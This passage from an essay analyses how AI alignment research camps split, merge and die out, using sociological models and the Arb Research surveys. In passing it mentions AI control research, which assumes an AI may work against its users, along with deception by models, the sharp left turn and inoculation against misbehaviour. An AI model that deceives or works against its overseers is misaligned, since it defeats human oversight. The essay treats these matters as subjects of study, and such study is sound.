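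Ngo is more reliable about his own motives than about other people's. He has withdrawn a claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back a paper on how performance grows with scale, after others showed that OpenAI delayed it for about six months. He also moved towards thinking that work on human feedback had been a reasonable bet when he learned that Yudkowsky had liked one of the papers, on training models to summarise text. Yudkowsky liked it because the researchers had expected the method to fail under too much optimisation pressure and had measured when it did. His praise shows that the most prominent theorist could still accept evidence from the other camp. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, a field stays divided permanently only when the camps stop accepting each other's evidence.

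### The events against the predictions

| Event | Who parted from whom | Stated reason | Size and support at the time | Camps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Christiano turns to machine learning, 2015–16** | One theorist from MIRI's approach | Prosaic AI is possible, and work on it can start now | Probably under 100 people in the whole field, with grants starting to grow | Two |
| **Interpretability arrives, from about 2016** | Nobody within alignment | Researchers can explain networks from the inside | A small group with posts at Google and later at OpenAI and Anthropic | Three |
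| **Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI, 2020–21** | Colleagues who used the same methods | How a company should develop AI safely | Company funding far larger than the earlier grants | Three |
| **Nanda's team changes its aims, 2025** | The team from its own earlier programme | Simpler methods did better on practical tasks | Well-funded teams in several companies | Three, one of them divided |

The group sizes are rough, but they count against one explanation of the first event, that schools split because members want to stand out. If that were true, the largest schools should split first, but in 2015 the theorists were a small group in a tiny field. The explanation fits the interpretability dispute better, since a great many people were working on sparse coding by 2025.

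The collaboration model partly predicts where the field divided. Christiano wrote with MIRI's researchers in 2013, with people from Google Brain in 2016 and with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018, so his co-authors changed as his views did. But he was already writing about machine learning the year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. This order only suggests that his views changed first, because conversations that left no record may have come earlier still.

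Collins would expect an able associate of a founder to take up a distinct position just as support for the field was growing, as Christiano did. The tone of the dispute fits Collins's account less well, because Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in public for years, mostly about technical questions, without the bitterness of Marx's attacks on Bakunin. Collins would also expect Christiano to develop his distinct views as the new places opened up, but he seems to have developed them earlier.

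The account of schools as rival bets explains timing best, because in 2016 and 2025 the technical reasons came before the change of camp or programme. It explains what happened next less well. Ngo thinks events have vindicated the prediction in Christiano's post, since AI has come much closer to general intelligence without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. If the theorists had disagreed only about that prediction, they should have joined the prosaic camp. Many didn't, because they could accept the prediction and still doubt that prosaic methods would align the resulting AI. Ngo himself moved the other way, from the companies to agent foundations.

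The main limit on this test is the field's age. By Collins's measure, a generation that began with MIRI's founding will end around 2033, and one that began with the prosaic turn of 2016 will end around 2049. No camp has yet had to replace its founders, and some founders are still moving between camps. Christiano, for example, did theoretical work at the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI, spent time in government, and has recently said he will return mainly to theory. The alignment record can therefore help explain why researchers split, but it can't yet show which camps will find successors, which is what the law of small numbers concerns.

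## Mergers, absorptions and coalitions among alignment camps

If Collins is right about declining schools, we would expect alignment camps with little support to be combining their doctrines. The theorists are the obvious camp to check, because their share of the field's people and money has fallen for a decade and their main institution has stopped doing technical research.

### MIRI changes course

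MIRI gradually gave up its role as the home of agent foundations. In 2020 it reported that the private research programme it had started in 2017 had largely fallen short of its hopes. In January 2024 it made its first priority policy, specifically an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, followed by public communication and then research. It had become more pessimistic that technical work could succeed unless policy gave the field more time. By mid-2024 it no longer supported an agent foundations team.

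*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the second edition of a survey that Arb Research updated in 2025, concluded that "MIRI is a policy org now." MIRI's own statement was milder, since MIRI kept some research, and it didn't blame a shortage of money. Agent foundations lost its main employer because MIRI stopped believing that the work would produce results in time, which is closer to Kitcher's model than to Collins's collapsing monasteries.

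The 2024 and 2025 surveys list Sam Eisenstat, a former MIRI researcher, with John Wentworth, an independent theorist, under *natural abstractions*, the hypothesis that many different minds learn to divide the world into similar concepts. Abram Demski, another former member of the team, is the only researcher the 2025 survey lists under tiling agents. Vanessa Kosoy, who is building a mathematical theory of learning agents, had MIRI among her funders in 2023. A year later her funders were EA Funds, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA, a British government research agency. The theorists lost their common employer, but most of them seem to have found other support and kept working on the same subjects.

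Demski also describes a convergence. In the passage that closes Arb Research's 2025 review, he says that over ten years in AI safety he saw research partnerships drift apart, usually over "matters of taste". Then one spring his conversations changed, starting with one he had with Scott Garrabrant, another longtime MIRI researcher, about a talk Demski had been giving for a year. He felt that he and his colleagues had arrived at "a shared space". This is evidence that old associates moved closer together, but it doesn't show that rival schools joined. Collins would expect old associates to do this after their group lost its base, but Demski credits the conversations and doesn't mention institutions.

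### A common venue for mathematical alignment

The larger gathering of theorists was ILIAD, a conference in Berkeley in late summer 2024. Its organisers wanted to bring together more than 100 researchers to build scientific foundations for alignment. They announced four main subjects, whose researchers ask quite different questions.

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| **Singular learning theory** | How does the shape of a network's possible solutions affect what it learns, and when? |
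| **Computational mechanics** | What must a system keep track of in order to predict the future? |
| **Causal incentives** | Given a diagram of what causes what, which things would an agent gain by influencing? |
| **Agent foundations** | What are agents and goals, however somebody builds them? |

Singular learning theory measures how much room there is around a good solution. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, a and b, and its error is a² + b². The settings with an error below ε form a disc of area πε, so tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the area a hundredfold. If the error is a²b² instead, the good settings form a cross along the two axes. Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the same tightening shrinks the area only about sixfold. The theory predicts that learning tends to favour roomier regions like the cross. Timaeus, a research group founded on this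 idea, estimates the amount of room during training to detect when a network reorganises itself.

Computational mechanics starts from the data. If a sequence comes from a machine with three hidden states, the best predictor keeps a probability for each state. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they give a point in a triangle. Researchers at Simplex, a group that applies this theory to neural networks, looked for the triangle in a network's activations and found it. The two results are compatible, so a person could hold both theories, but neither result confirms the other theory. An agent foundations researcher could accept both and still ask whether they apply to an AI that isn't a neural network.

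The groups share a preference for mathematics and some donors. The 2024 survey reports publicly announced funding for 2023–24 of $700,050 for Timaeus, $123,000 for Kosoy's agenda, $74,000 for Simplex and $60,000 for Dovetail, a small agent foundations group. The total is less than $1 million, under a sixth of the $6.4 million reported for Redwood Research's work on controlling untrusted AI systems. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the first three, and EA Funds or its Long-Term Future Fund supported all but Simplex. ILIAD charged nothing for admission and offered financial help to those who needed it, so it too depended on donors.

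These groups were poor, but most were not in decline. The survey for 2023 put Timaeus's funding at $145,000, and Simplex and Dovetail were new entries in 2024. Collins's rule applies when a base shrinks, so only the researchers from MIRI clearly meet its condition.

ILIAD gave the theorists a shared venue and, at most, a coalition, but it didn't merge their groups either. The organisers published proceedings and held a second conference in 2025. Arb Research's 2025 list still has separate headings for developmental interpretability (Timaeus's subject), the geometry of representations (which includes Simplex), natural abstractions, Kosoy's agenda and agent foundations, and a newcomer who likes all of them still has to pick one group's problems to work on.

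### Three lists of agendas

The surveys for 2023, 2024 and 2025 allow a rough count of what happened to alignment work in general. They divide the work into *agendas*, each of which may be a method, an aim or a group of collaborators. The counting rule used here has four parts.

1. Count each of the most detailed headings that has its own description, and count a heading that appears twice only once. Leave out sections on companies and organisations with mixed work.
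2. An agenda is *kept* if its heading is the same apart from small changes of wording. It is *renamed* if the same description, or the same people doing similar work, appears under a different heading.
3. Agendas have *merged* if two or more earlier headings lead to one later heading. An agenda has *divided* if the reverse happened.
4. An agenda has *vanished* if no later heading takes it up, and it is *new* if no earlier heading leads to it.

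| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agendas at the start** | 48 | 46 |
| **Kept** | 29 | 13 |
| **Renamed** | 5 | 13 |
| **Merged** | 4 into 2 | 8 into 4 |
| **Divided** | 0 | 1 into 2 |
| **Moved to the section on organisations** | 1 | 0 |
| **Vanished** | 9 | 11 |
| **New** | 10 | 42 |
| **Agendas at the end** | 46 | 74 |

Several of these decisions could go the other way. In 2023, for example, researchers at Anthropic pursued an agenda of training models to reason aloud in readable English. In 2024 a different group proposed keeping a model's written reasoning honest by having another model paraphrase it. In the count, the first agenda disappears and the second is new, but a more generous reader would consider them the same agenda under a new name.

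The first comparison is more reliable because the compilers changed their categories little. Four of the nine vanished agendas were the work of one or two people. The compilers renamed "prosaic alignment" to "iterative alignment" that year because they thought a name should be one "the people covered would endorse", but the heading still covered the same people and methods.

In 2025 the compilers rebuilt the list, splitting and merging agendas and choosing headings based less on particular leaders and more on the type of solution. Five of the eleven headings that disappeared, such as "EleutherAI interp", had named teams whose members may now be working under other headings. Nor do the 42 new headings all represent new lines of work. Ten of them are kinds of *evals*, tests of what a model can or will do, which the previous list had mostly kept under one or two headings. Arb Research thinks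 the field is growing by about 20 percent a year, while the number of headings rose by 61 percent.

Some entries also contain mistakes. A commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* pointed out that three publications listed for his company had correct links but invented titles, and that a critique of its work didn't seem to exist. The compilers had used language models for sorting and extracting details. Mistakes like these don't change a count of headings much, but they make any single entry weak evidence for what happened to a camp.

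### Merger: guaranteed safe AI

One of the mergers in the first comparison also happened outside the list. In 2023, researchers had two similar plans for AI with mathematical safety guarantees. David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed an "open agency architecture", in which AI would help build a detailed simulation of the world, people would say which futures they preferred, and a formal check would show that the AI's plans respected those preferences. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed "provably safe systems", in which an AI must supply a proof that an action stays within set limits before anyone carries it out. The compiler of that year's list wrote that he hoped the two plans would merge.

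By 2024 some alignment camps had merged under the name *guaranteed safe AI*, with a joint paper and a common scheme. In this scheme, a system has a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a checker that allows an action only if it can show that the action meets the specification. If an AI running a chemical plant asked to open a valve, the checker would use the model to calculate the resulting pressure and refuse the request if it couldn't rule out an explosion. People wouldn't need to know what the AI was thinking, but they would need a model whose concepts matched the things they cared about, and the survey counts that as an unsolved problem.

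*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* also describes "some big differences" between the teams. One concerns the specification. Dalrymple's plan asked people for their preferences about the future, whereas Nora Ammann, who commented on the survey, said it might be enough to specify which states are unsafe. The teams merged part of their doctrine but kept their own staff and recruited separately.

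Collins would expect growing schools to split, but the guaranteed safe AI teams merged while support was growing. ARIA had just put tens of millions of pounds behind Dalrymple's plan. The beginnings of a split, which fit Collins's theory better, appeared by 2025. The 2024 list had named the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio under guaranteed safe AI, but he now had a separate heading for "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and make predictions without pursuing goals.

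### Absorption: methods that everybody uses

A camp is *absorbed* when its methods become routine for people who don't see themselves as its members. This has happened most to prosaic alignment. The 2024 survey estimated that more than 1,000 people were doing iterative alignment, yet labelled it a "non-agenda". The compilers had to supply its theory themselves, including the assumptions that AI will improve smoothly and that deceiving people will be hard for a model on its first attempt. In 2025 Arb Research called the work "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious".

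Prosaic alignment in the narrow sense may have stopped being a camp because it succeeded. Companies took up its ideas so widely that the people using them no longer needed the name or the argument, and people who don't see themselves as a group aren't a school. Collins's account doesn't easily explain this outcome, because it covers how schools lose when nobody takes up their ideas.

Shard theory is a smaller example. Its proponents, including Alex Turner, held that training leaves a mind with many separate influences, or *shards*, each triggered by particular situations, rather than a single goal. The 2024 survey described the work of the theory's "descendents" as "more of an empirical ML agenda". The 2025 survey had no shard theory heading. It listed Turner among Google DeepMind's safety researchers and among those working on *inoculation prompting*, which asks a model to misbehave mildly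 during training so that it learns to treat the misbehaviour as following a request and is less inclined to behave badly elsewhere. He and others had moved from a theory of minds to methods that a company could use.

### Extinction: a project without successors

In 2023 the list included a small group of independent researchers who had set out to describe the *sharp left turn*, a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its good behaviour doesn't. They had then moved on to studying idealised goal-seeking in general. Their output for that year was a post-mortem, and in 2024 the entry was gone. No one took up the agenda, but the researchers stayed in the field. One of them, Thomas Kwa, later worked at METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by themselves.

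This is extinction on a very small scale. It lacks the feature that matters most to Collins, a new generation that refuses the work, because nobody died or retired. A line of work can also survive the end of its team. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research, dissolved in 2024, and Arb Research finds "no named successor" to it at the company. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, moved to Anthropic, and *weak-to-strong generalization*, the team's method of supervising a strong model with a weaker one, still had its own heading in 2025, with people from other institutions under it.

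### Coalition: a letter across companies

In July 2026, employees of rival AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", supporting a common policy on the development of advanced AI. The letter doesn't require signatories to share a research approach. One who trains models on human ratings and one who traces circuits inside models can both agree with it and still compete for the same recruits. That would make the signatories a coalition rather than a merged camp.

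The letter is only a possible example of a coalition between camps, for two reasons. First, its signatories work for different employers, but most alignment researchers at different companies use similar methods. If nearly all the signatories belong to the prosaic camp, the letter is an agreement within one camp. Sorting them by research approach would show whether they do. Second, signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than the alliances that the six orthodox Hindu schools kept up for centuries. A coalition of camps would have to keep acting together even when the policy put one of them at a disadvantage.

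The letter resembles the unity Collins sees in a movement before its victory. It doesn't look like an alliance of the weak, since the signatories' companies were among the best-funded in the field's history. Collins would expect the signatories to quarrel if governments or companies adopted the policy and somebody had to decide what it meant in practice.

### More camps, or two hostile sides?

Nicholas Kross, a writer on alignment, argues that the field should encourage more camps. Kitcher's first model gives a reason to agree, because in it too few people take up the neglected method. This reason applies fairly strongly to alignment, where nobody yet knows which approach will work.

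One reply comes from his second model, in which a method needs a minimum number of people, so a field gains nothing from many camps of one or two people each. In 2024 the survey estimated that work on the boundaries between agents had the equivalent of half a full-time person, Dovetail had two and Kosoy's agenda had three. Encouraging a dozen more agendas of that size could spread the same few people even more thinly. Donors who accept Kross's conclusion might do better to help some existing small camps grow large enough to train successors.

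Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an organiser of ILIAD, has the opposite worry, that the field is splitting into two hostile sides. Disputes over control show how this could happen. *Control* researchers assume that an AI may be working against its users and look for ways to get useful work from it safely. One reader of the 2024 survey called the turn towards control a way of giving up on alignment. Another replied that control increases the margin of safety while alignment research continues. If the first view spread, researchers could come to see two compatible kinds of work as opposing sides.

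The lists give his worry little support so far, because many people appear on both sides however the field is divided. Kosoy works on abstract theory, and ARIA pays her for work on guaranteed safe AI. Leo Gao appears under both sparse coding and monitoring what models write as they reason. But shared headings are a poor measure of hostility. Arb Research found technical critiques "somewhat rare", which could mean that the camps get along or that they have stopped reading each other. The second would be the dangerous case in Weatherall and O'Connor's model. Researchers could check which is true by counting how often each camp cites the other's results as a reason to change its own plans.

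### The mergers against the predictions

The table below sets out what came before each of the three cases in which theorists or their neighbours drew together.

| | Support beforehand | Joint work beforehand | Accepted result or shared tool | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Guaranteed safe AI** | Growing | Little, until the joint paper | Formal proof, as a shared tool | Partial merger of doctrine |
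| **MIRI's former theorists** | Lost their employer | Years of it | No result that settled a dispute | Some convergence, separate projects |
| **ILIAD** | Small, and growing for several groups | Little between the four subjects | Mathematics in general | Shared venue |

Only MIRI's theorists fit Collins's rule that a loss of support leads schools to unite, and even they had never belonged to rival schools. The collaboration model predicts their convergence equally well, since they had worked together for years. That model doesn't explain guaranteed safe AI, because the joint paper was part of the merger and so can't also be its cause. A shared tool explains that merger best, as the account of schools as rival bets would predict, although both plans were built around formal proof from the start. The similarity of the two plans in 2023 also fits the model of Mäs and colleagues.

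Collins's rule about numbers fits the lists somewhat better. Crowding by itself should cause more extinctions than mergers, and over the two comparisons 20 headings disappeared while 12 merged into six. But if the number of schools is limited, there should also be less room for new ones as the field fills, and the lists gained 52 new headings in the same period. Most of these are too small or loosely organised to be schools, so the lists can't show whether room is running out.
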